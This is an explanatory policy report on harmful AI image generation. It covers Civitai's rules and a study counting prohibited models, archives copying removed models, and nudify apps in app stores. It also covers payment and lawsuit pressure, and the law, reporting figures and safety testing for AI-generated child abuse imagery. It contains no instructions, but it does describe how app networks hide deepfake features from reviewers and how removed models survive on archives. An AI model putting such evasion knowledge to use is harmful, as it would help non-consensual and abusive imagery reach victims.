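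Pressure from payment firms works quickly and across borders, which laws seldom do. But a payment firm earns little from any one model-sharing site and risks its reputation by continuing to serve it, so it has little incentive to distinguish a lawful fetish from abuse, or a satirical model of Vladimir Putin from a model of a private woman. Civitai's April rules mostly dealt with lawful fantasy, and the site did not fully ban models of real people, the group most at risk, until a month later.

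Civitai survived. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) lists new features as late as November 2026, including more tools for training models.

### A count of 23,947 models

The broadest evidence on where such models are now comes from Wang, Xu and Lin's *Monet* (September 2026). They searched eight hubs, including an archive that collects models from the others, and counted the models that their makers advertised for services that hub rules prohibit or restrict.

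1. They read the rules of seven hubs and sorted everything that any of them prohibited or restricted into ten categories with 17 subcategories. The archive publishes no rules.
2. They searched the hubs with 99 terms drawn from those rules and found 42,906 candidate models.
3. An AI model, GPT-5, read each model's page and kept the 28,948 that clearly made pictures from text.
4. GPT-5 then compared each page with the 17 subcategories. It placed 23,947 models in at least one.

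Two experts checked a random sample of 500 at each of the last two steps. At the final step, the classifier was 90% accurate. About 12% of the labels it gave were wrong, and it missed about 6% of the labels it should have given. Some errors were simple misreadings. For example, one model's page discouraged political manipulation, but the classifier treated the page as offering it.

Wang and colleagues call a model "harmful" if its advertised use breaks the rules of any one of the seven hubs, even if the hub that carries it allows that use. All 23,947 models are harmful in this sense, which is much broader than the usual one. The table shows the four largest subcategories and the one for real people. A model can belong to more than one subcategory.

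| Advertised use | Models | Hubs that restrict it (of seven) | Does Civitai restrict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised poses, angles or props | 17,499 | 3 | No |
| Explicit anatomy and fetishes | 9,623 | 4 | Yes |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 9,065 | 7 | Yes |
| Realistic-style sexual content | 5,934 | 3 | No |
| Real people's likenesses | 935 | 7 | Yes |

Sexual content of all kinds, much of it lawful adult material, made up 75.74% of the models. More than a third of the models infringed someone's intellectual property, typically by copying a cartoon or game character. That may cost a company money, but it is different from making a fake nude of a classmate. The most serious entries, the 935 models of real people and another 1,105 that the classifier placed under sexual content involving minors, were a small part of the total.

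Wang and colleagues' count of 935 is far below the almost 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues found a year earlier. Civitai's ban must explain some of the difference, but the two counts also used different methods. Hawkins and colleagues collected every model on Civitai that its maker had labelled as a celebrity model, while Wang and colleagues relied on search terms and a classifier that tended to miss real people's names. Makers also have more reason to be discreet about such models now that the hubs forbid them.

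An updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives a much higher number, over 29,000 suspect models on Civitai and Hugging Face (a general site for sharing AI models) in May 2026. This figure comes from a search for words that often accompany abusive models, but several of those words are ordinary descriptions that would also match innocent models.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models worked as advertised. They ran 170 of them on harmful prompts and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched their advertised purpose, the models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for the ordinary models they were built from. The gap is modest, so taking down an add-on often does little to limit what a user can generate. Add-ons for a particular face are probably an exception, because their value lies in the likeness, which a harmfulness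 score doesn't measure.

### Did the models move?

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its new rules, a large batch of its models appeared on the archive. More of the models in the study date from April 2025 than from any other month. The archive holds 61.87% of that month's models, and 78.91% of those arrived on 24 April. Combined with Civitai's own total for April, these percentages imply a batch of at least about 570 models. Wang and colleagues describe it as a migration and suggest that stricter rules may have influenced where developers put their work.

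The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the archive exists to preserve models that hubs delete, and Civitai had just announced that it would delete some. But the evidence fits copying better than migration. Everything the study found on the archive is a copy from another hub, and hundreds of copies in a single day look more like one automated import than like hundreds of developers deciding to leave. Copying also leaves the original in place. One could test whether the rules prompted the copying by checking whether the batch consisted mainly of the kinds of model that Civitai had just banned. If it was a cross-section of the whole site, the archivists may have been copying everything they could.

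Uploads to Civitai itself barely changed, with 451 new models of the kinds studied in April and 446 in May. These counts are a poor test of whether the rules deterred uploads. Civitai didn't restrict the largest group, sexualised poses, so there was little reason to expect that group to shrink. The April rules also came only a week before the end of the month, and the ban on real people came late in May. Wang and colleagues searched the hubs long afterwards, with data running to May 2026, so models that Civitai had deleted by then would be missing from both months. If April's uploads included more of these deleted models than May's, the true fall was larger.

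The most direct sign that removal fails is that people could still get 997 models through the archive after Civitai had taken them down. These make up 11.99% of the archive's 8,318 entries and about 4% of all the models in the study. Judging the ban requires knowing what share of deleted models survived somewhere, which neither percentage measures. The archive could have saved nearly everything Civitai removed or only a small part of it. The study also counts each version of a model separately, so the 997 entries may represent considerably fewer distinct models.

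Wagner and Cetinic had a list of at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people that disappeared from Civitai after the May ban. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers had put more than 5,000 of these back online, or about one in ten. Others may have survived elsewhere or on private computers. The volunteers seem to have lost many models because Civitai removed them sooner than they expected. One volunteer told the group that "many thousands" could not be backed up.

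All 3,820 archived files that Wang and colleagues traced to Hugging Face came from just 424 accounts, so Hugging Face could remove many of the restored copies at once. However, its content policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people when 404 Media checked. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share digital fingerprints of the models they remove, so that each can recognise copies of what another has banned.

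### Available is not the same as used

An archived model harms nobody until someone downloads it and makes a picture, so download counts matter, but the study's counts seem implausible. It gives an average of 23,023 downloads per model on the archive and 1,549 per model on Civitai, or about 192 million downloads in total for the archive's models and 17 million for Civitai's. That would mean an archive that mostly points to files on other sites had over eleven times the downloads of a hub with at least 12 million visitors a month.

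More likely, the archive copies the download count along with the rest of a model's page. Wang and colleagues don't say whose downloads these are, but the most popular entry, with 19 million, is a copy of another hub's listing. If the counts are copied, they measure how popular the models were before anyone archived them, not what happened after a ban.

There are a few signs of how users responded. Maiberg quotes one prolific maker of non-consensual pictures, who complained in an online group that the removals "really affect me" but expected the setback to be temporary, since the models' original makers could upload them elsewhere. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article posted on Civitai, found that users published 12% fewer pictures and other generations on the site in the first four days of July than in the same days of the previous four months. Those four days include an American holiday,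 and the figure covers every kind of content.

Better evidence comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which collected posts over 41 days in early 2026 from an anonymous forum where people request and make sexual fakes. The posts linked to 1,451 models that the makers described as explicit, and 98.7% of these went through one unnamed archive. Of the models in that archive, 63.0% had disappeared from their original hub at least once. So people who make these pictures share archived models and can still get them after removal. But these are some of the most committed users, and a study of this forum would miss casual visitors who looked for a model on Civitai, found nothing and gave up.

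### What criminology has found

Criminologists have argued about the same problem for decades. If a city improves the locks and lights on one street, burglars may move to the next. This is called displacement, and it is the standard objection to situational crime prevention, which tries to make a crime harder to commit in a given setting without trying to change the offender.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 observations of what happened to crime beyond the measure's target. The review found displacement in 26% of the observations and a fall in crime beyond the target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Where crime did move, the amount displaced was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

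*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of policing in small areas, concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and less likely than a spread of benefits to nearby areas. Guerette and Bowers worked on both reviews, so the later one is not an independent check. The research funder 3ie gives the later review a confidence rating of "low" in its map of evidence on the rule of law.

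The 26% measures how often researchers noticed any displacement, not how much of the crime moved, so it can't be used as the displaced share in the formula for harm averted. The reviews do give good reason not to assume that everyone who meets an obstacle will find a way around it. Offenders are often less determined than people imagine, and many stop when a crime becomes inconvenient.

It is less clear that this carries over to model files. Each displaced burglar has to find a new street, but one volunteer can copy a model to another site at almost no cost, and any number of people can then use it. Nearly all the models can therefore stay available even if most users never follow them. For example, if 1,000 people a month used a model before a hub deleted it, and 200 of them later find it on an archive, the model is still fully available but only 20% of its use has moved.

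Offenders can also change methods instead of moving elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit add-ons for particular people were of famous women, but 55.78% of the fakes on the forum showed people who were not celebrities. They present this as a shift, because earlier research had put the share at 4.7%. However, that research had examined a site that accepted only celebrities. Hubs seldom had a ready-made model of the non-celebrity victims to delete. Newer tools can work from one photograph, so Civitai's ban on real people mainly protects celebrities. For everyone else, the general sexual models matter more, and Civitai still allows many of those.

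## Nudify apps: blocking through app stores, payments and lawsuits

A nudify tool is an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A nudify service that refused to make such pictures would have nothing to sell, whereas OpenAI loses little by refusing to make sexual pictures of real people, so a nudify service's own rules offer little protection. ClothOff, one of the best-known services, makes customers agree not to upload other people's pictures without consent, and has claimed that its software cannot process images of minors, but pupils in Spain and New Jersey have used it on girls at school.

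An effective block on a nudify service has to come from a court or from a company the service depends on, such as an app store or a payment firm. Many of the apps that campaigners and reporters call nudify apps are ordinary photo editors with poor filters. Their developers can fix the filters and still have a business, so pressure works differently on them. Counting these editors as nudify apps also makes the nudify trade look much bigger than it is.

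### Victims and users

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, questioned them online in September and October 2024, recruited the minors through their parents or carers, and weighted the answers to match the census. Among those aged 13 to 17, 6% (about 45 teenagers) said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Another 10% said they personally knew a victim, and 13% knew someone who had used AI to make or share such pictures of minors, according to Education Week (2025).

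The figures for knowing someone involved are a poor guide to how many pupils that is, because a whole school can hear about one incident. The wording of the questions may also have confused some teenagers, since only 31% of those surveyed for Thorn's *Deepfake nudes and young people* had heard of the term "deepfake nudes".

A survey taken three months later, reported in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), produced far higher figures. Steel asked 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 about software that "shows what individuals might look like without clothing", with answers on a five-point scale from never to regularly. Of these, 55.3% said they had used such a tool at least once, most often on a picture of themselves, and 36.3% said someone had made an image of them without permission, six times Thorn's rate.

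The figures for victims are probably much too high, although Steel calls them a lower bound. Only 967 of 9,098 parents let their child take part, after seeing the questions, and families with some experience of the problem may have been more willing to agree. More worryingly, 264 of the 936 people who started the survey gave an age outside 13 to 17, although Steel had recruited them through parents of teenagers. Many panel members were evidently careless or not the people they were supposed to be, and an age question would not have caught all of them. Thorn's 6% is more believable, though it may be somewhat low because victims do not always know a picture exists.

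Surveys elsewhere used different questions. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* cites one in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes in British schools, which could include seeing one. It also cites a Spanish study in which one in five participants said someone had used AI to make naked images of them before they turned 18. Few of them considered this abusive or illegal.

Male respondents in Steel's survey made nudified images of their peers more often than female respondents did, both with and without permission. The few people in Thorn's survey who admitted to making deepfake nudes of others said they had found the tools through app stores, ordinary search engines and social media.

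The school cases fit that description. In 2023 police in a town in southern Spain investigated pictures of at least 20 girls aged 11 to 17. Fifteen local boys had made them with ClothOff, and they received suspended sentences for distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The same year, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey used ClothOff on ordinary photographs of girls downloaded from social media.

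Earlier research reviewed by Steel found that victims avoid social media, feel powerless and, when in public, worry about who has seen the pictures. In Thorn's survey of young people, 84% called deepfake nudes harmful. Thorn's *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* lists emotional distress and damage to reputation as the most common reasons. But 16% thought the images were "not real" and so not serious.

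People who make these pictures often share them. All ten perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had done so, mostly in private messages to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or their own friends. One man had considered posting fakes of his ex-partner on pornography sites to hurt her career, but shared them only on WhatsApp. Ten volunteers cannot represent all perpetrators. Still, a law that makes websites take pictures down does little about pictures shared in private chats, which is a reason to try to stop people from making them.

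### What a 13-year-old's account could reach

The Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates large technology companies, tested Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. Its report *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) describes the third test, from October. The testers set up two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for an invented 13-year-old American boy, and turned on parental controls for one account with each company. They searched for 14 terms, installed the first 15 apps from each search, and tried to use them to undress women in AI-generated photographs.

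The accounts could reach 135 apps that the project classed as nudify apps. According to the analytics firm AppMagic, these apps had a total of 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Many had ratings that allowed children to install them, because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps.

EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that Apple's parental controls cut the number of apps a test account reached from 61 to 24. On Google, the account with controls reached 51 apps and the one without reached 47. The testers acted as the parent and approved every download that the age rating allowed. A real parent might have refused, but would have had little reason to refuse a photo editor rated suitable for a 13-year-old.

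The 5.5 billion downloads do not measure demand for fake nudes, because the project counted any app that could show a person fully or partly naked, or put them in a bikini or lingerie. It did not specify how many of the 135 apps could make a full nude, and Apple disputed the "nudify" label for some editing apps. The search terms also brought general products into the count. Both stores blocked the four most explicit terms, and Apple blocked a fifth. Of the terms that still worked, eight had no sexual meaning, such as "AI photo editor", and only one in Apple's store and two in Google's were requests for adult content.

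The table compares the three tests. The January figures come from Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* and the April figures from its *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. The last two columns show the totals divided by the number of apps.

| Test in 2026 | Apps | Downloads | Revenue | Downloads per app | Revenue per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
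| January | 64 | 705 million | $117 million | 11 million | $1.8 million |
| April | 38 | 483 million | $122 million | 13 million | $3.2 million |
| October | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 41 million | $29 million |

The average app in October had nearly four times the downloads and about 16 times the revenue of the average app in January. The nudify business cannot have grown that much in nine months, so the wider search must have included some very popular editing apps, which probably account for most of the 5.5 billion downloads.

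Even the January total included general apps. One app in that test offered ready-made templates for removing clothes and had a little over 10,000 downloads. Another, which let people try on outfits, had more than 10 million. Its Polish developer said the app was never meant to make nudes and released a stronger filter for the Android version within days.

*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), a later opinion piece by a campaigner, wrongly presents the apps' $3.9 billion in revenue as money that Apple and Google made. The stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and much of that would come from people editing pictures for ordinary reasons.

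The number of apps is still a fair measure of access, because an image editor used to make a nude of a classmate does the same harm whatever other customers use it for. Weak filters are also common. beSpacific's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used* (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nude deepfakes.

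### App stores

Apple and Google both banned these apps before the tests began. After the January test, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, about 40% of the apps that came up in the project's searches could still show a woman nude or scantily clad (18 of 46 at Apple and 20 of 49 at Google). Apple removed 15 of those and Google removed seven. By late September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps from the third test and Google had removed six. Removed apps kept working on phones that already had them, so removal affects only new customers.

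The pressure changed some products. Two apps that had made nudes in January would produce nothing more revealing than a bikini in April. In April, a search for "nudify" in the stores still led to several working apps, and the stores suggested further search terms. By October both stores blocked that search, although they still showed the teenager's accounts ads for nudify apps.

Lawsuits against the stores may also work. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple removed several nudify apps in July 2026 after legal action over claims that it had let them stay. On 16 October, three days after the project asked for comment on its third test, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and tightened its rule against hidden features.

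Even strict rules are hard to enforce when apps hide their features. In early November, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as harmless tools (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). The operator's server showed some users the deepfake generator and others only a language course or a workout coach (Bot Mutiny, *Nudify Apps Network*, 2026). An app reviewer could easily get the harmless version. Apple removed 19 of the apps (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026).

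### Advertising

In June 2025 Meta promised to crack down on ads for nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram, and it sued a Hong Kong company behind several of the apps. Meta ran more than 25,000 such ads in 2025, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. At least 4,431 of the ads Indicator found had appeared since 4 December, about six months after the promise.

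These numbers cover only the advertisements one publication could find. They do not show how many advertisements Meta rejected, or whether the total was rising or falling, but they rule out anything close to an effective ban. Some of the advertisements seem to lead to scams that never deliver a picture. These scams may discourage a few buyers, but that would not be a result of Meta's enforcement.

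Meta also says it banned the operator of the 400-app network in 2025, but the operator still had apps in Apple's store in November 2026.

### Payments

ClothOff sells credits that customers spend on pictures. To keep using PayPal, it disguised the payments by sending them through other websites. PayPal banned such sites several times, but ClothOff kept operating. Press reports in July 2025 put its annual budget at about €3 million and said it planned to expand in Germany, Britain, France and Spain.

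Civitai, by contrast, rewrote its rules within weeks when payment firms objected. It had a public name, known owners and lawful customers to keep, so it had good reason to negotiate. When a service already hides behind other websites, a ban can only make hiding more expensive. ClothOff may have lost some sales after each ban, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

### Hosting

The best-known case of a supplier cutting off a site is that of MrDeepFakes, which was for sharing deepfake pornography and was not a nudify tool. It had 12 million monthly users in late 2023 and closed on 4 May 2025, saying that an unnamed "critical service provider" had stopped working with it.

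The provider may not have been the only reason the site closed. Several news organisations had been investigating who ran it, and three days after the closure they identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that deepfake sections on other sites did not shrink afterwards. But the closure did end a forum where members paid each other for custom videos. Buyers and sellers would have had to find each other again elsewhere, which is harder than finding another nudify app.

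Few suppliers have followed. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that many technology companies were still providing services to nudify websites in late 2025, often for money. Ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

### Lawsuits against operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued ClothOff and 15 other deepfake pornography websites in August 2024. A girl from the New Jersey high school sued ClothOff in October 2025, with help from a Yale law professor, and asked the court to shut it down. The same month, Italy's data protection authority banned the service from processing Italian users' personal data.

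ClothOff is difficult for courts to reach because the company that runs it is registered in the British Virgin Islands and has staff in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine. By July 2025 the company also owned at least ten similar services, so it would still have others if a court closed one website.

The legal pressure had not reduced ClothOff's audience by the autumn of 2025. According to Indicator, its main website had 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. News of the girl's lawsuit may have drawn some curious visitors. ClothOff is only one of the 16 defendants in San Francisco. If it was among Indicator's ten leading sites, which together grew by only 4%, the other nine probably lost visits overall, and ClothOff may have been taking customers from its competitors.

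Companies that supply the software behind nudify apps are a more promising target. According to the New Jersey lawsuit, ClothOff also supplies its software to other websites and apps. Closing one of those would achieve little, but closing the supplier could disable many at once. Makers of general models can also be suppliers, and they are much easier to find. One app in the April test made its nudes with Grok. The app's developer, in Tokyo, said it had not known that Grok could produce such extreme pictures, and tightened the moderation settings.

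### Operators return, but do their customers?

Operators come back after they are blocked. ClothOff kept operating despite PayPal's bans and two lawsuits, the operator of the 400-app network kept operating after a ban from Meta, and each of the three app-store tests found dozens of apps. Many people conclude from this that removals are pointless.

The other reading is that operators lose casual customers with each removal. Direct evidence is thin, since nobody has published how the number of new users changed after a removal. But the young people in Thorn's survey who made deepfake nudes had found their tools in app stores, search results and social media feeds. A 14-year-old who would try an advertised app on a classmate's picture may not go looking for one if the advertisement never appears.

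Both readings can be true, and how often the stores remove apps matters a great deal. In an invented example, a nudify app gains 10,000 new users a month. After the store removes it, the operator needs a month to launch a copy, which then takes three months to climb steadily back to 10,000 a month. If the store removes each version six months after the previous removal, the operator gains 35,000 new users in that time, compared with 60,000 without removals. If the store removes each version after three months, the operator still returns every time but gains only about 13,000 over the same six months, less than a quarter of the number without removals.

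Some of those customers would install a competitor's app instead, so the number of pictures would fall by less. To prevent this, a store would have to remove similar apps at the same time. In 2026 Apple and Google mostly acted after campaigners or journalists gave them a list of apps. This happened every few months, and the lists covered only the apps those people had found. Both companies can see how quickly a removed app's successor regains its installs, so they are best placed to work out how often they need to search for these apps.

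## Child sexual abuse material: an absolute ban and the problem of testing for it

Companies disagree about nudity, celebrities and guns, but every mainstream provider forbids child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without exception. For example, Amazon, which makes its own image models, signed industry principles on CSAM in April 2024 and forbids customers to use its AI services to harm or abuse a minor.

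Wrongly refusing harmless requests is easier to accept here than for other subjects, because nobody has a legitimate need for the forbidden pictures and they cause serious harm even when they are synthetic.

### The harms claimed for synthetic images

Many synthetic images show a real child. *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, reports more than 275 identified victims in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life. This is the best-documented harm, and the true number of victims is certainly higher, since that figure includes only children who were identified.

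A second harm comes from training. Offenders have trained models on photographs of real abuse, so the new pictures draw on images of past crimes. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds abuse imagery and has it removed, found models with the likenesses of 128 named victims. Developers of ordinary models can also include such photographs in their training data by accident, as the LAION-5B case showed.

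Offenders also use fake images for extortion. NCMEC has seen them blackmail children who had refused to send a nude picture. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 80,000 reports of sexual extortion of all kinds in 2025, but gives no figure for how many involved a synthetic image. In Britain, children can report intimate pictures of themselves to Report Remove, a service that tries to keep the pictures off the internet. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Children have been able to mark a picture as fake only since 2025, so part of the rise may come from more children using the option.

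The last claim is that police waste time looking for children who do not exist. Nobody seems to have measured this, and synthetic images are still a small part of the workload. NCMEC's staff labelled 14.6 million files in 2025 alone, and have labelled about 158,000 as AI-generated since 2023. But a synthetic picture can take more staff time than the average file. Software recognises pictures that NCMEC has seen before, so staff can concentrate on new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger. A synthetic picture is usually new, and a realistic one looks like a case that needs an urgent search.

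### The law on children who do not exist

Laws differ on wholly synthetic images, which depict no real child.

| | Making or sharing a wholly synthetic image | Keeping one at home |
|---|---|---|
| UK | A crime | A crime |
| EU | Depends on the member state | Depends on the member state |
| US | A federal crime if the image is obscene | Constitutionally protected, according to one federal appeals court, even if the image is obscene |

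British law is the simplest. It treats a realistic synthetic image like a photograph, and a separate statute covers drawings and cartoons. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it an offence to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised for making CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is for people who modify models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The Act took effect on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

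The EU has no uniform rule on synthetic CSAM. When the IWF published *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, its review of 2025, some member states had not made such material illegal, and legal definitions varied. A proposed directive would make it a crime throughout the EU to make or distribute synthetic CSAM or instructions for abusing children. The EU's separate ban of December 2026 applies to generators without adequate safeguards, not to people who possess the images.

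American law is harder to follow because the First Amendment protects pictures as speech, and the Supreme Court allows exceptions for two different reasons. Governments may ban obscene material because of what it shows. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The other exception covers sexual images of real children and is based on how they are made. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that governments may ban these images even if they are not obscene, since each one records a child's abuse and its circulation adds to the harm.

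The same distinction applies to possession. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects keeping obscene films at home, but *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states ban possessing sexual images of real children, because a state may try to destroy the market that leads to their abuse.

In 1996 Congress extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law covered pictures that were not obscene, and making them had involved no real child, so neither of the two reasons applied. The government had four further arguments:

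- Offenders might use the pictures to seduce children.
- The pictures might encourage viewers to commit abuse.
- Banning them would help to eliminate the market for real images.
- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a real image was real.

The Court rejected all four. It did not consider a separate provision on innocent photographs of real children altered to look sexual, though it remarked that such altered images affect the interests of real children.

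Congress tried again in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies whether or not the child exists. Prosecutors later used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of making images with Stable Diffusion and sending some to a minor. The deputy attorney general said in the Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images but kept the charges of producing them, distributing them and transferring them to a minor.

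On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld that decision. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the ruling. *Stanley* applied rather than *Osborne* because prosecutors conceded that the images showed no real child and relied only on possession at home. They asked for an exception to *Stanley* using arguments that the Supreme Court had rejected in 2002. The 2002 ruling had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and child abuse, but the appeals judges found that the government had offered none.

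The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it doesn't protect anyone who shares the images. It may not help many people who keep AI-generated images at home either, because they have often made the images there too, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The appeals court did not decide whether *Stanley* could also protect someone who makes an obscene picture at home and never shows it to anyone.

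Two of the three judges added an opinion asking for more guidance from the Supreme Court. They pointed out that synthetic images in 2002 were much easier to tell from photographs than today's are. They also raised an argument the government had not made, that synthetic images could add to the demand for real ones if developers or offenders train models on real abuse images. Demand for real images was the concern in *Osborne*.

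### What the reporting figures count

IWF and NCMEC publish the figures that journalists and politicians quote most, but the two organisations count different things.

IWF counts images that its analysts have found or received reports of and judged to be criminal. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the newest figure, 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. That is a steep rise, but 2025 was a low year for still images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 AI images and videos for 2024 and 2025. Of these, 8,029 were from 2025 and 13 were videos from 2024, which leaves nearly 7,000 still images in 2024, compared with 4,586 in 2025. The count therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising in 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's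 total will be about 12,600, well above both earlier years.

The number of videos, by contrast, rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF's analysts think some makers switched from stills to video as the tools improved. IWF warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In 2025, AI-generated pictures made up only 1% of the 449,298 images it acted on.

NCMEC mostly receives reports from companies. American companies must report suspected CSAM once they know about it, but they can choose whether to look for it using NCMEC's list of known images. A company that scans thoroughly will therefore report more than one that doesn't, even if its users behave no worse. Five companies sent over three quarters of the reports in 2025.

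Reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase did not come from new images. The reporting form had a single box marked "Generative AI", and the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for synthetic pictures, written requests, and old abuse photographs in training sets. Amazon ticked it for the last of these, and sent about 1.1 million reports from automatic scans of its training data. When people at Amazon later checked the images, 99.6% were false alarms. Amazon confirmed 4,376 images and withdrew the other reports.

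That is about 250 false alarms for every confirmed image. Such a sensitive scan makes sense for cleaning training data, where losing a million harmless pictures out of billions matters little, but much less sense for reporting crimes. NCMEC complained that it could not check the files because Amazon had not included them.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the 2025 total. All the numbers are minimums.

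| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse images in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded picture and a written prompt | 30,000 |
| Users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
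| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's scans, about 330,000 reports remain, five times the total for 2024. Including them, the increase is 22-fold. NCMEC says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI material, the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. Only the 7,000 in the third row clearly concern users who had made or kept synthetic images. The attempts in the fourth row may include many that a filter stopped, so an increase there could mean either that more people are trying or that companies are catching more attempts.

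Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". NCMEC's later breakdown suggests this was too strong. The single box on the form exaggerated the number of reports about synthetic images, but companies also fail to label much of the synthetic material they send. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff put that label on more than 158,000.

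Neither organisation can count pictures that never leave their maker's computer.

### Why a developer cannot simply try

A developer can test whether a model will draw a rifle by asking it for one, but testing for CSAM in the same way could be a crime. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that the law has made no exception for testing, so most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

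A developer can test the parts of the system that can be checked without a forbidden picture. It can check whether the filters refuse a written request while the generator is switched off. It can measure how well a classifier recognises children in ordinary photographs, as OpenAI did in 2025. It can also study a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did when they tested the filtering of training data. Each method leaves a gap. A refusal test doesn't show what the model would generate if a request got past the filter, and nobody can confirm that a stand-in behaves like the forbidden material without making that material.

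As a result, the public evidence is weakest for the most important category. OpenAI's test results for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have no separate row for sexual images of children. Amazon says it knows of no case in which its models have generated CSAM, but this is reassuring only to the extent that Amazon has been able to check.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a way around this. Ministers would be able to authorise AI developers and charities, such as IWF, as testers, according to *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The testers could try, under strict conditions, to make a model produce CSAM. AISI said it would work with the Home Office and outside experts on rules to stop the material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect the wellbeing of those who view the results. The plan also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII),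 according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

The Crime and Policing Act gives a minister a delegated power to let "relevant organisations" possess a prohibited generator for purposes such as testing, according to the government's factsheet of May 2026. The Act does not itself authorise anyone, and the factsheet names no testers and gives no date for the first tests.

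Testing will also be voluntary. IWF points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models before release or to share what they find, and the children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be mandatory. A voluntary scheme will probably attract the developers who already take the most care. It should still help them by showing, for the first time, whether their indirect methods are accurate.

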